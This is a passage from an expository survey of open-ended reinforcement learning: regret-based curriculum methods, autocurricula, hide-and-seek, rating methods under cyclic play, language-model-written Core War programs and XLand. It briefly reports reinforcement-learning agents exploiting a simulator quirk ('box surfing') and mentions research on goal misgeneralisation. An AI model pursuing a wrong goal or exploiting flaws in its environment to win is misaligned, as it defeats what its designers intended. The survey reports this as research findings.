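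Jiang and colleagues proved a guarantee for PLR that limits the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium. This regret may exceed the best possible by up to 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where p is the share of episodes on replayed levels and all scores lie between B⁻ and B⁺. With scores from 0 to 1 and p at one half, the allowed excess is 1, as large as any regret could be, so the guarantee is empty. The excess disappears in robust PLR, a modified method that uses new levels only for scoring and discards the experience gathered on them, so that the student learns only from replayed levels. Like PAIRED's, this guarantee holds only at an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues had no proof that training reaches one.

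PLR has no antagonist, so it has to estimate regret from the student alone. The student's network includes a value function V, a running prediction of the reward still to come. Jiang and colleagues used two estimates:

- Positive value loss (PVL) is (1/T) · Σₜ max(Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0). Here δₖ is the surprise at step k, the amount by which the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction. The factors γ and λ make later surprises count less, and T is the length of the episode. A high value means that things often went better than the student expected.
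- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is (1/T) · Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)), the best score the student has ever had on the level minus its current prediction, averaged over the episode.

Even with these rough estimates, PLR trained better students. Both versions outperformed PAIRED's three-billion-step result well before 250 million training steps. In a car-racing game, Jiang and colleagues generated practice tracks from 12 control points and tested the drivers on 20 copies of Formula 1 circuits, which are too intricate for 12 points to describe. Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR, although it learned from half as much driving. PAIRED did badly because its teacher found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The tracks became simpler over time, and the student drove poorly even on easy ones. Adding replay to PAIRED helped, but the result was still worse than training on random tracks.

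Random generation finds useful levels only while they are reasonably common. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by building on levels that have already proved useful. Its method, ACCEL, starts with simple levels such as empty rooms. After the student practises on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random edits, such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the edited level if its estimated regret is high. ACCEL uses estimated regret in place of POET's fixed score limits, and trains one general student instead of a population of specialists. The method assumes that a small edit changes regret only slightly.

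On mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, in which an episode can last more than 5,000 steps, students trained with ACCEL reached the goal in 53 percent of attempts and those trained with PLR in 25 percent. The other methods failed. The successful students roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping a wall on their left. This works in any maze whose walls are all connected, so the test mostly shows whether a student learned one useful rule.

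Parker-Holder and colleagues also used the walking robot from POET. On courses that met all three of POET's conditions for extreme difficulty, ACCEL's students finished 12 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for PLR's, and ACCEL needed less than half a percent of POET's simulated experience. The researchers then rebuilt six courses that POET's specialists had solved. Nine of ten ACCEL students solved at least one of these courses at least once in 100 attempts, but they rarely succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because each POET specialist had practised on one exact layout, while ACCEL's students faced a new layout with the same settings on each attempt.

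Robust PLR and ACCEL have since become standard tools. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, uses both as adversaries to train agents to avoid goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar levels.

### What the regret estimates measure

Replay depends on scoring levels correctly, and Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the usual scores do not track regret. Their student was a simulated robot navigator trained with PLR. They gathered 2,500 random levels, with equal numbers from each tenth of the range of success rates, and compared the student's success rate on each level with the level's PVL and MaxMC scores. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with how much the student could still learn. PVL correlated weakly with how much it could still learn, but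 was so noisy that it ranked many solved levels alongside useful ones. The student was therefore spending much of its training on levels it had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings predicts its future reward poorly.

Their remedy, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), replaces regret with the score p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. It tests the student on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest scores. The factor p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. Mitsides and colleagues later adopted the same score for Craftax. If the student's scores on the three mazes above are treated as success rates, the easy and impossible mazes score 0 and the learnable one scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so SFL chooses the same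 maze as PAIRED but needs no antagonist. SFL beat the earlier methods in four environments, mainly on the levels where each student did worst. In the single-robot navigation task, all methods had similar averages over the whole range of levels.

Rutherford and colleagues also found that the fault lies in the estimates of regret, not in the theory. When they scored levels by 1 − p and chose only from solvable ones, which comes close to true regret, training worked about as well as with SFL. Without that restriction it worked poorly because impossible levels dominated. Calculating exact regret requires knowing which levels are solvable, which is unknown in complex environments.

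SFL needs many extra attempts to measure the success rate p, applies only where an attempt either succeeds or fails, and cannot distinguish a hard level from an impossible one when p is 0. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies SFL beyond games and mazes, to driving, where most rewards come from rare events such as arriving or crashing.

Other researchers have tried to fix the regret estimate instead. *TRACED* (2025) revises it to account for how one state of the environment leads to the next. *SPADE* (2026) brings a regret signal to environments generated as executable code. It reports that an earlier method, CENIE, effectively combined regret with a bonus for levels that lead the student into unexplored situations.

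*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed repair of these regret estimates. They point out that PVL gives high scores to levels where the student does better than expected, but the student usually does worse than expected on hard levels. MaxMC needs at least one good attempt. If the student has never solved a maze, R_max and the regret estimate are both 0, although the true regret may be close to 1.

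Maximised negative advantage (MNA) estimates regret from promising positions that the student failed to exploit. Suppose the student's predicted score is 0.3 at the start of a maze, rises to 0.8 when it picks up a key, and falls to 0 when it wanders off. If the prediction of 0.8 was right, a policy that continued well from the key could earn about 0.8, so the regret at the start is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This reasoning requires accurate predictions and an environment without randomness. Learned predictions can be too optimistic, so the method gives a score of 0 to any level that the student has never solved, which also discards hard levels that have solutions.

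Mead and colleagues tested MNA on mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route and the student has to fetch a key first. Few random mazes require the key, and those are the ones the student most needs. PLR did very poorly with either old estimate but was the best replay method with MNA. SFL also did poorly, perhaps because it considers only the final result of an attempt. DEGen, a learned teacher, got the best results. It builds each part of the maze just before the student sees it, so it receives reward throughout the episode. Its lead grew with maze size, but its training takes about four times as long as PLR's.

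A large comparison in October 2026 raises doubts about how much of the benefit comes from finding weaknesses at all. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula, giving every method the same student and the same number of training steps. No method was among the best on every robot and every set of levels. These are the success rates for one robot, the Unitree Go1:

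| Curriculum | Random terrain, low difficulty | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels from the full range | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Random easy levels | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% |
| Hand-designed ladder of difficulty | 62.3% | 45.8% |

Training on easy levels, with no search for weaknesses, accounted for most of the gain on random terrain. ACCEL did better than easy levels alone on the held-out terrain, but a rule that gives a robot harder terrain when it succeeds and easier terrain when it struggles did just as well as ACCEL. Parker-Holder and colleagues had similarly found that starting with simple levels mattered more than editing levels for their walking robot.

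### MAESTRO: choosing the level and the opponent together

All the levels so far test a student alone or among obstacles. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, extended regret-based design to games for two players. The difficulty of a level then depends on the opponent. An open field is dangerous against a player who attacks head-on, while winding corridors suit a defensive one. A teacher that chooses the level and the opponent separately can miss the hardest combination, as in this table of a student's regret:

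| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Level 3 has the highest average regret of any level, and opponent C has the highest of any opponent. But pairing them gives a regret of only 0.4, compared with 0.6 for opponent A on level 1.

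MAESTRO keeps a population of frozen earlier copies of the student, each with its own buffer of levels on which the student did badly against it. The algorithm usually picks the opponent whose buffer contains the highest regret, but every other opponent has a small chance of being picked. It then either replays a level from that buffer or tries a new random one and stores it if the regret is high. As in robust PLR, the student learns only from replays. Freezing the opponents keeps the stored regret estimates valid, since a level's regret would change if the opponent kept learning.

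For two-player zero-sum games, Samvelyan and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, the student plays an equilibrium strategy over a regret-maximising set of levels, against opponents who know which level they are on. If both players see everything, the student plays a Nash equilibrium on each of those levels. Whether training converges to such an equilibrium remained an open question.

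MAESTRO was tested in two games. In LaserTag, two players on a grid try to tag each other with beams, and each sees only the five-by-five area in front of it. In MultiCarRacing, two cars race one lap and can push or block each other, and the first car to reach a piece of track earns twice as much as the second. The total reward depends on how much of the track the cars cover, so the race is not strictly zero-sum and the theorem does not quite apply.

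The methods compared with MAESTRO combined two ways of choosing levels, at random or by PLR, with three ways of choosing opponents from the student's current or earlier versions. All methods played one another on human-designed levels that none had trained on, 13 in LaserTag and 21 Formula 1 circuits in the racing game. In LaserTag, each pairing matched ten training runs of one method against ten of the other. MAESTRO had the best overall results in both games. It also beat specialist agents on four LaserTag levels and three circuits. The specialists had trained on those levels for the same number of updates, while MAESTRO's student had never seen them.

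These matches come closer to a strategic measure than any of the maze scores, because the opponents pursue their own goals. Researchers could use them to score an outside agent if it uses the same observations and controls. The ranking looks steady across training runs. However, a round-robin score depends on who else enters, and Samvelyan and colleagues describe the racing game as non-transitive, so other entrants could change the order. The matches also fail the requirement for adapting opponents, because a rival reacts to the student's moves during a match but learns nothing about the student between matches. The researchers did not check whether the ranking predicts results in any other game.

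### Why the teacher's levels make a poor test

In all these methods the designer is an adversary during training, but the levels it produces do not respond to the agent. PAIRED places every wall before the student takes its first step, so a student that finds a way through a level can use the same route every time.

In two designs, the teacher acts during the episode. One teacher pushes a hopping robot, and the other, in DEGen, extends a maze as the student explores it. Neither teacher was present during testing. Dennis and colleagues tested the robot under changed mass and friction, and Mead and colleagues tested the student on finished mazes.

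The stored levels are also specific to one student, because the curriculum and the student shape each other during training, as *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes. Scores on these levels are therefore hard to compare between agents, and researchers in this field test on separate levels.

For years researchers mostly chose the test levels by hand. Dennis and colleagues drew mazes that a person would find challenging, and later researchers reused or extended the collection. Parker-Holder and colleagues copied PAIRED's results from the earlier work by Jiang and colleagues instead of rerunning the method. By 2026 a set of eight mazes had become customary, and Mead and colleagues used it, adding locked doors for their key experiments. MAESTRO was likewise tested on the Formula 1 circuits that Jiang and colleagues had used.

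The mazes are thus a shared test in practice, but they no longer distinguish well between methods. ACCEL's typical success rate on its maze collection was already close to perfect in 2022, and Rutherford and colleagues found that most methods did about equally well on their hand-designed mazes. They also objected that such levels are arbitrary and give little information about the worst cases that minimax regret is supposed to protect against.

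They proposed a different procedure, which samples 10,000 random levels known to have solutions, tries the student ten times on each, and selects the fraction where it did worst. It then retests the student on those levels and reports the new average. The retest matters because a student can do badly on some levels just by chance. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that a student with a true success rate of 50 percent on every level would appear to score 19 percent on its worst quarter of levels if the same four attempts per level were used both to select the levels and to score them.

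Gilewicz and colleagues also published a common test suite for legged robots, with seven kinds of structured terrain that no method trains on, each at four strengths. It is the most deliberate attempt at a shared test in this line of work. On three of the five robots, the method that did best on random terrain was not the best on the suite, so the ranking of methods depends on which terrain is used to test them.

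The mazes and terrains meet the first requirement for a strategic measure for agents built to fit the simulator. They can also meet the second if researchers fix the levels and repeat the runs, as Gilewicz and colleagues did with five runs of each method. They cannot meet the third because they contain no rivals, and none of these studies tested whether the scores predict success against other agents. The Formula 1 circuits did not test strategy until Samvelyan and colleagues added a second car.

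## Opponents as the source of new problems: autocurricula

Most of the systems described so far use a generator or a teacher to invent new problems. Other learning agents can do this instead, because whenever one player finds a better way to play, the problem changes for the other players.

### How solving one problem creates the next

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, introduce autocurricula with two games on a 19-by-19 grid. In the first, a single player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the grid with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent, who places a white stone after each black one, is enough to turn this into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

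Leibo and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call the "problem problem", the labour of designing enough interesting environments to keep artificial agents learning. They argue that nature never faced this bottleneck because living things create problems for one another. For example, early photosynthesising organisms added oxygen to the air, and later organisms had to adapt to it or came to depend on it.

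An autocurriculum is the sequence of challenges that arises when agents adapt to one another, where a challenge is a change in how well a policy does compared with its alternatives. When one player in a two-player game switches to a new strategy, the other player's best response changes too, and it has to learn a new sequence of elementary actions to carry out that response. The first player may then have a reason to switch again. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents have to try actions that look inferior in order to discover anything new. In an autocurriculum, an agent that always does what seems best still runs into unfamiliar situations, because its rivals keep adapting in ways that make its old behavior less effective. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

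Cooperation can also create new problems. If herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing more animals, and together they ruin it. They can agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but then each would rather leave the punishing to someone else, which is a new problem of the same kind. Solving that may require another institution, with its own burdens to share.

The challenges do not necessarily get harder. In a game with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect the players to approach a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the players may instead keep adapting without learning anything that lasts, as a population that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again.

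Forgetting can cause the same kind of cycling in richer games. An agent that trains only against its latest opponent may forget how to beat an older one, so that an abandoned strategy starts to work again. Successful self-play systems, which train an agent against copies of itself, therefore usually include many varied earlier copies among its opponents. Some forgetting is harmless. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, rediscovered several patterns known to human Go experts during training and later dropped some of them for new variations.

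For complexity to keep growing, then, the game needs more strategies than the players can soon exhaust, and the players need to remember old solutions. Leibo and colleagues suggest that long cultural memory allowed humans, unlike other animals, to stop cycling through the same strategies. A larger population has more competition, which encourages innovation, and is less likely to lose a useful skill when one craftsman dies. These are hypotheses, and the essay reports no experiments of its own. Its best evidence is that self-play kept finding new strategies in Go and chess, two games already known to be unusually deep.

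### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested the idea at OpenAI with a game of hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. It sees only what is in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone in front of it.

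A game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move during the first 40 percent. At each later step, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. Agents lose 10 points for straying too far from the play area, and they get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

All agents used the same neural network, which trained by playing against itself. Up to six strategies appeared in turn:

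1. The hiders run away and the seekers chase them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million games, the seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before they build.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter.
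6. The hiders lock every box and ramp before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing was possible because a quirk in the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. Its discovery shows how thoroughly competing agents explore an environment, but the skill would be useless in a world without the quirk. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that this game probably cannot produce a seventh strategy. Its autocurriculum is long but finite, which fits the condition that a game must have enough strategies to keep the players busy.

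The progression needed a great deal of computation. The standard set-up, which learned from batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours, to reach the ramp defence. Halving the batch size hardly changed the number of games needed, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached that stage. Progress also depended on giving the value function information about the whole play area during training. When it received only the agents' own observations, the agents never got past using ramps within the same computing budget.

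Varied levels were just as important in hide-and-seek. With random walls, all six strategies appeared even when each team had one agent and the number and shapes of the boxes were fixed. Without random walls, only four appeared with teams of one to three agents, and only two with single agents. In some of these simpler settings, the hiders used boxes as movable shields and never built a shelter. Opponents pushed the agents to improve, but the agents also needed procedurally generated variety to keep them from settling on a simpler answer, so hide-and-seek is not evidence that opponents alone are enough.

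Changing the rules also led to unexpected play. In one variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

### What the hide-and-seek agents could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues designed five tests in the same simulator because watching videos and counting moved boxes does not show how capable an agent is. For each test, they took a policy trained on hide-and-seek, reset its final layers and trained it on the new task. They compared it with a policy that started from random weights and with one first trained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited. In the counting test, they instead froze the policy and trained only a new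 output layer.

| Test | Task | Hide-and-seek policy compared with the others | Across the six strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind a wall, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration | Very good at the first, then lost |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both | Improved at every stage, 20 percent in all |
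| Sequential lock | Find four boxes in three rooms and lock them in an order that the agent must discover | Slightly better than both | Improved |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both | No clear relation |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random weights, reached slightly more slowly | No clear relation |

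In the shelter test, agents that had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games learned to build one around a cylinder no faster than a network that had never built anything. On the two building tasks, policies from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. Baker and colleagues suspect that the learned skills are entangled in the network and hard to reuse in a new task. They conjecture that the gains on the other tests come from reused ways of representing the world.

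The tests also show why the sequence of strategies is a poor measure of ability. A sixth-stage policy plays more sophisticated hide-and-seek than a first-stage policy but is worse at keeping track of hidden boxes.

These scores meet the first requirement for a strategic measure, but only for agents with the same sensors and actions. They may not be repeatable, because most comparisons rest on three training runs and the differences are small. The scores cannot meet the third requirement because the tasks contain no opponents. Baker and colleagues did not check whether the scores predict results against other agents.

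### Scoring progress when the opponents also learn

The game's reward is an even less useful measure. If the hiders' score stays level for a million games, both teams may have improved equally, or neither may have improved. The score can also fall while a team is improving. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they had discovered the defence against box surfing, probably because a team of one or two often did not have time to lock every box.

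Researchers who evolved competing populations met this difficulty much earlier. Biologists call it the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. If predators and prey both get faster, the predators catch no more than before. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) argue in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* that a graph of a population's success over time is "effectively meaningless" in such cases, because success is measured against opponents that change from one generation to the next.

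In a simulation, unlike in nature, individuals can be matched against opponents from the past. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed a test called "current individual versus ancestral opponents", or CIAO. After a run, the researcher takes the best individual from each generation of one population and plays it against the best opponent from the same generation and from every earlier one. For example, the champion of generation 5 plays the opposing champions of generations 0 through 5. The researcher then records each result as a shade on a grid.

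Cliff and Miller predicted two patterns in the grid. With steady progress, champions beat older opponents by larger margins, and the grid shades smoothly from dark to light. With regular cycles, a champion beats its recent opponents but loses to some older ones, and diagonal bands appear.

Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 real grids in the literature, none with regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they called tartan. Some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as a sign of cycles, so Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors, where the right answer is known. In the simplest version, two populations of 20 players each had genes that set the chances of playing rock, paper or scissors. The populations cycled about once every 40 generations, and the bands were clear once the researchers blurred the image to remove small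 details. In more complicated versions, both irregular cycles and random drift produced tartan, so a tartan grid alone is not enough to tell which of the two is happening.

An agent that beats all its ancestors may still lose to unfamiliar opponents. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress, against past opponents, and global progress, against opponents that the agent's lineage has never met. Matches against ancestors can detect forgetting, since a champion that loses to an opponent its ancestors used to beat has lost a skill. But they measure historical progress at most, and a test of strategic ability needs to measure global progress. Simione and Nolfi judged that no experiment in competitive coevolution had yet shown long-term global progress. Most often, populations repeatedly abandoned and rediscovered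 similar strategies.

### Ratings, cycles and copies

One alternative is to play many agents against one another and rate them all together. But a cycle among the agents makes the usual ratings depend on who happens to be in the pool. Suppose that A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each wins half its games, so all three have a win rate of 0.5. Now add B′, an exact copy of B, which draws level with B on average:

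| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against B′ | Against C | Average without B′ | Average with B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | – | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B′ | 0 | 0.5 | – | 1 | – | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.33 |

A now looks twice as good as C, even though C beats A every time. No agent has become better or worse. A has two opponents in the pool that it beats, while C has two that it cannot beat.

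The Elo system, which chess players use, has the same weakness. It gives each player i a rating rᵢ and predicts the chance that i beats j as

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

The ratings settle where each player's predicted wins, summed over all opponents, equal its actual total. Without B′, all three agents get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance in every match, although every result is certain. With B′ in the pool, A settles roughly 90 points above B and 180 above C, so Elo gives A about a 74 percent chance of beating C.

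This problem also occurs in real systems. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examines published results for eight Go programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo. A version that relied on a value network beat one that relied on a policy network in 70 percent of games. The policy-network version always beat an older program called Zen, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60 percent of games. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. An extension of Elo that gives each program two more numbers to capture cyclic relations predicted the right favourite in all three.

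Better predictions do not determine which agent should rank first, so Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging. It uses a game in which two managers each choose an agent from the pool, or a random mixture of agents, to play the other's choice. The method finds the mixture that the managers choose at the Nash equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's rating is its average result against that mixture, so each opponent affects the rating only in proportion to its weight in the mixture.

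In the original pool, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a weight of one third each. When B′ arrives, B and B′ split B's share and get one sixth each, while A and C keep their thirds. If a match against oneself counts as 0.5, A's average becomes

(1/3 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 0.5

and the other three agents also average 0.5. The copy has no effect, and the method correctly reports a tie. Balduzzi and colleagues do the calculation with log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), in place of win rates p, so that a tie comes out as 0, but the weights in this example are the same. If one agent in a pool beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that agent, and the method rates everyone by their results against it.

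Nash averaging also works for agents and tasks, with one manager choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks that are hardest for them. This gives POET the rule it lacked for weighting courses, under which a hundred courses that all test the same skill get the same total weight as one. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best programs of the time, although the programs had looked superhuman on simple averages. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

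Nash averaging rates agents only against others in the pool, so if none of them exploits a weakness, the ratings do not reflect it. A tiny change in the results can also shift the ratings sharply. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three agents tie at 0, and such a change drops one of them to −1.5. This makes the rankings less repeatable than one would like, although they are less easily distorted by copies of the same agent.

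Later work has tried to extend the method. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a general rating that guarantees copies leave the ratings unchanged. According to the paper, earlier extensions to games with more than two players, or without strict opposition between players, lacked this guarantee. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a separate table of results for each context, so different agents can rank first in different contexts. It checks its equilibria by their exploitability, the most an opponent could gain against them.

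### Cycles at different levels of skill

How much damage cycles do depends on where they occur. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people play for fun are shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as the width. At the top and bottom, there are few ways to play, and the stronger strategy usually wins. In the middle, many styles counter one another, so cycles are common.

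Part of the case is a proof that long cycles exist. Two players can use their early moves to signal to each other which strategy they are following, as long as either can still win afterwards. Each then looks up who is supposed to win and plays accordingly, which allows any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the strategies. If each player can transmit n bits in this way, the game contains a cycle of 2ⁿ strategies, rounded down. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows about 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof shows only that the middle can be enormously wide. It does not establish the shape of the top, and no sensible player would use these strategies.

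Czarnecki and colleagues tested the shape experimentally. For each game, they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs by varying the search depth and including some programs that tried to lose. They played these against one another, found the equilibrium mixture, set aside the players in it as the strongest cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. The size of a cluster indicates how many mutually countering styles exist at that level. In games that people play, including noughts and crosses and Connect Four, the clusters were largest at middling strength. On a small Go board, some variety of style remained even at the top.

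The width of the top also determines how many old opponents an agent needs to train against. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a learner that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with an agent that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling among strategies. Populations above a critical size, which differed between games, reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment. This supports the advice to keep a varied set of old opponents and suggests that the set can shrink as the agents get stronger.

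Some games do not have this shape. In the Disc game, which researchers built to be purely cyclic, no population was large enough to escape the cycles. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces between battlefields, the clusters kept growing with skill. Czarnecki and colleagues regard such games as less relevant because few people play them for pleasure. There is less reason to set them aside when measuring strategic ability, since people often have to divide limited resources against a rival outside games. A single ranking is therefore more trustworthy among strong players of games like chess than among middling players or in games like Blotto.

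### Language models that write competing programs

In recent versions of the arms race, a language model writes a game-playing program, tests it against rivals and rewrites it. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) with the first such system, which included a game of pursuit and evasion. The 2026 experiments use Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells.

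A warrior tries to crash its rivals while it keeps running. Because nothing in memory distinguishes code from data, a warrior can overwrite its rivals' instructions, and even its own. Some warriors scatter fatal instructions across the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for the enemy before attacking. The score rewards both survival and killing. A battle between two warriors awards 2 points, spread evenly over its duration and split at each moment among the warriors still alive. If one dies halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and the survivor with 1.5.

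Digital Red Queen starts from one warrior. In each round, a language model evolves a new warrior to do as well as possible in a battle with all the previous champions, or with only the most recent few. The old champions never change. Within a round, the system sorts candidates by how many parallel threads they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best of each type. Sorting them this way protects unusual designs that may lead to something better later, and the search did worse when Kumar and colleagues removed it.

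The first experiment ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Warriors that the language model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7 percent of the human ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 283 of the 294, or 96.3 percent, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 percent. Each had specialized in beating its own target, much as POET's specialists had on their own courses.

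Kumar and colleagues then did 96 runs of many rounds, each starting from a different human warrior, and scored the champions in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written warriors. A run never trains against human programs other than its starting opponent, so this is close to a test of global progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense. The average share of human warriors that the champions beat or tied rose over the rounds, whether they trained against one previous champion or ten. One of the best champions beat 80 percent of the human warriors.

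Memory reduced the cycles, as Leibo and colleagues had predicted. When each new warrior trained against ten earlier champions instead of one, the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets among the champions fell by 77 percent. Champions from separate runs also drifted towards the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as they improved, although their code stayed as different as before. The drift was weak, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that full convergence would take exponentially many rounds, but it still makes champions from many runs less varied as test opponents.

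The score against human warriors meets the first requirement for a strategic measure, since any program written in the game's language can enter. It is probably repeatable, because each result averages 20 battles from random starting positions against the same human opponents. It fails the third requirement because the human warriors do not adapt to the newcomer between battles, and the old champions are also frozen during evolution. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether success in Core War predicts success in any other contest.

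They also suggest Core War as a benchmark for the language models that write the warriors, but it is unclear whether stronger models would score higher. In their preliminary experiments, larger models did not do significantly better than GPT-4.1 mini, the small model they used throughout.

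## XLand: generated worlds, games and co-players

Go, hide-and-seek and Core War have fixed rules, so self-play in them can give an agent increasingly strong opponents but cannot show how it would do at a game with different rules. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) varied the rules as well as the opponents. It introduced XLand, a 3D environment that generates landscapes and goals and draws co-players from a pool. The DeepMind team trained agents to play combinations they had never met. To judge these agents, the team needed a score that works across thousands of games with different goals and achievable rewards.

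### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task is one level of the environment, and it has three parts:

- The world is a landscape of floors and ramps at several heights, together with movable objects, the players' starting positions and one gadget for each player. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position.
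- The game gives one goal to each of two or three players. Players know their own goals but not each other's.
- The co-players are the policies that control the other players.

A task lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes. At each step a player gets a reward of 1 if its goal is true and 0 if it is not, for a maximum of 900. The agent sees the world in first person and receives its goal as a coded input, but it never sees its reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

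Stooke and colleagues build goals from four relations: near (within a metre), on, see and hold. Applied to two players, nine coloured objects and five floor colours, these give 212 basic statements, such as "the black cube is on the blue floor". A goal can also use the negation of any statement. An option is up to three statements joined by "and", and a goal is up to three options joined by "or".

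Hide and seek, the game that Baker and colleagues had studied at OpenAI, takes one statement per player:

- Seeker: see(me, opponent)
- Hider: not see(opponent, me)

A version of rock-paper-scissors called XRPS gives both players the same goal, with three options:

- Rock: hold(me, yellow sphere) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere) and not hold(opponent, purple sphere)
- Paper: hold(me, purple sphere) and not hold(opponent, purple sphere) and not hold(opponent, black sphere)
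- Scissors: hold(me, black sphere) and not hold(opponent, black sphere) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)

Purple therefore beats yellow, black beats purple, and yellow beats black. Unlike in the children's game, a player can see what its rival is carrying and change spheres at any time, so anticipating the rival's next move helps.

Stooke and colleagues measure how far the players' interests conflict by listing every combination of true and false statements in a game and keeping those in which at least one player earns a reward. Competitiveness is the share of these in which some players earn a reward and others do not. Suppose one player wants to hold the yellow sphere and the other wants to be near the yellow pyramid. Neither player earns a reward in one of the four combinations, both do in another, and only one does in the remaining two, so competitiveness is 2/3. Hide and seek and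 XRPS score 1, and a game in which both players have the same goal scores 0. Competitiveness depends only on the rules of the game, not on how it is played, so the example scores 2/3 even though both players can succeed at once.
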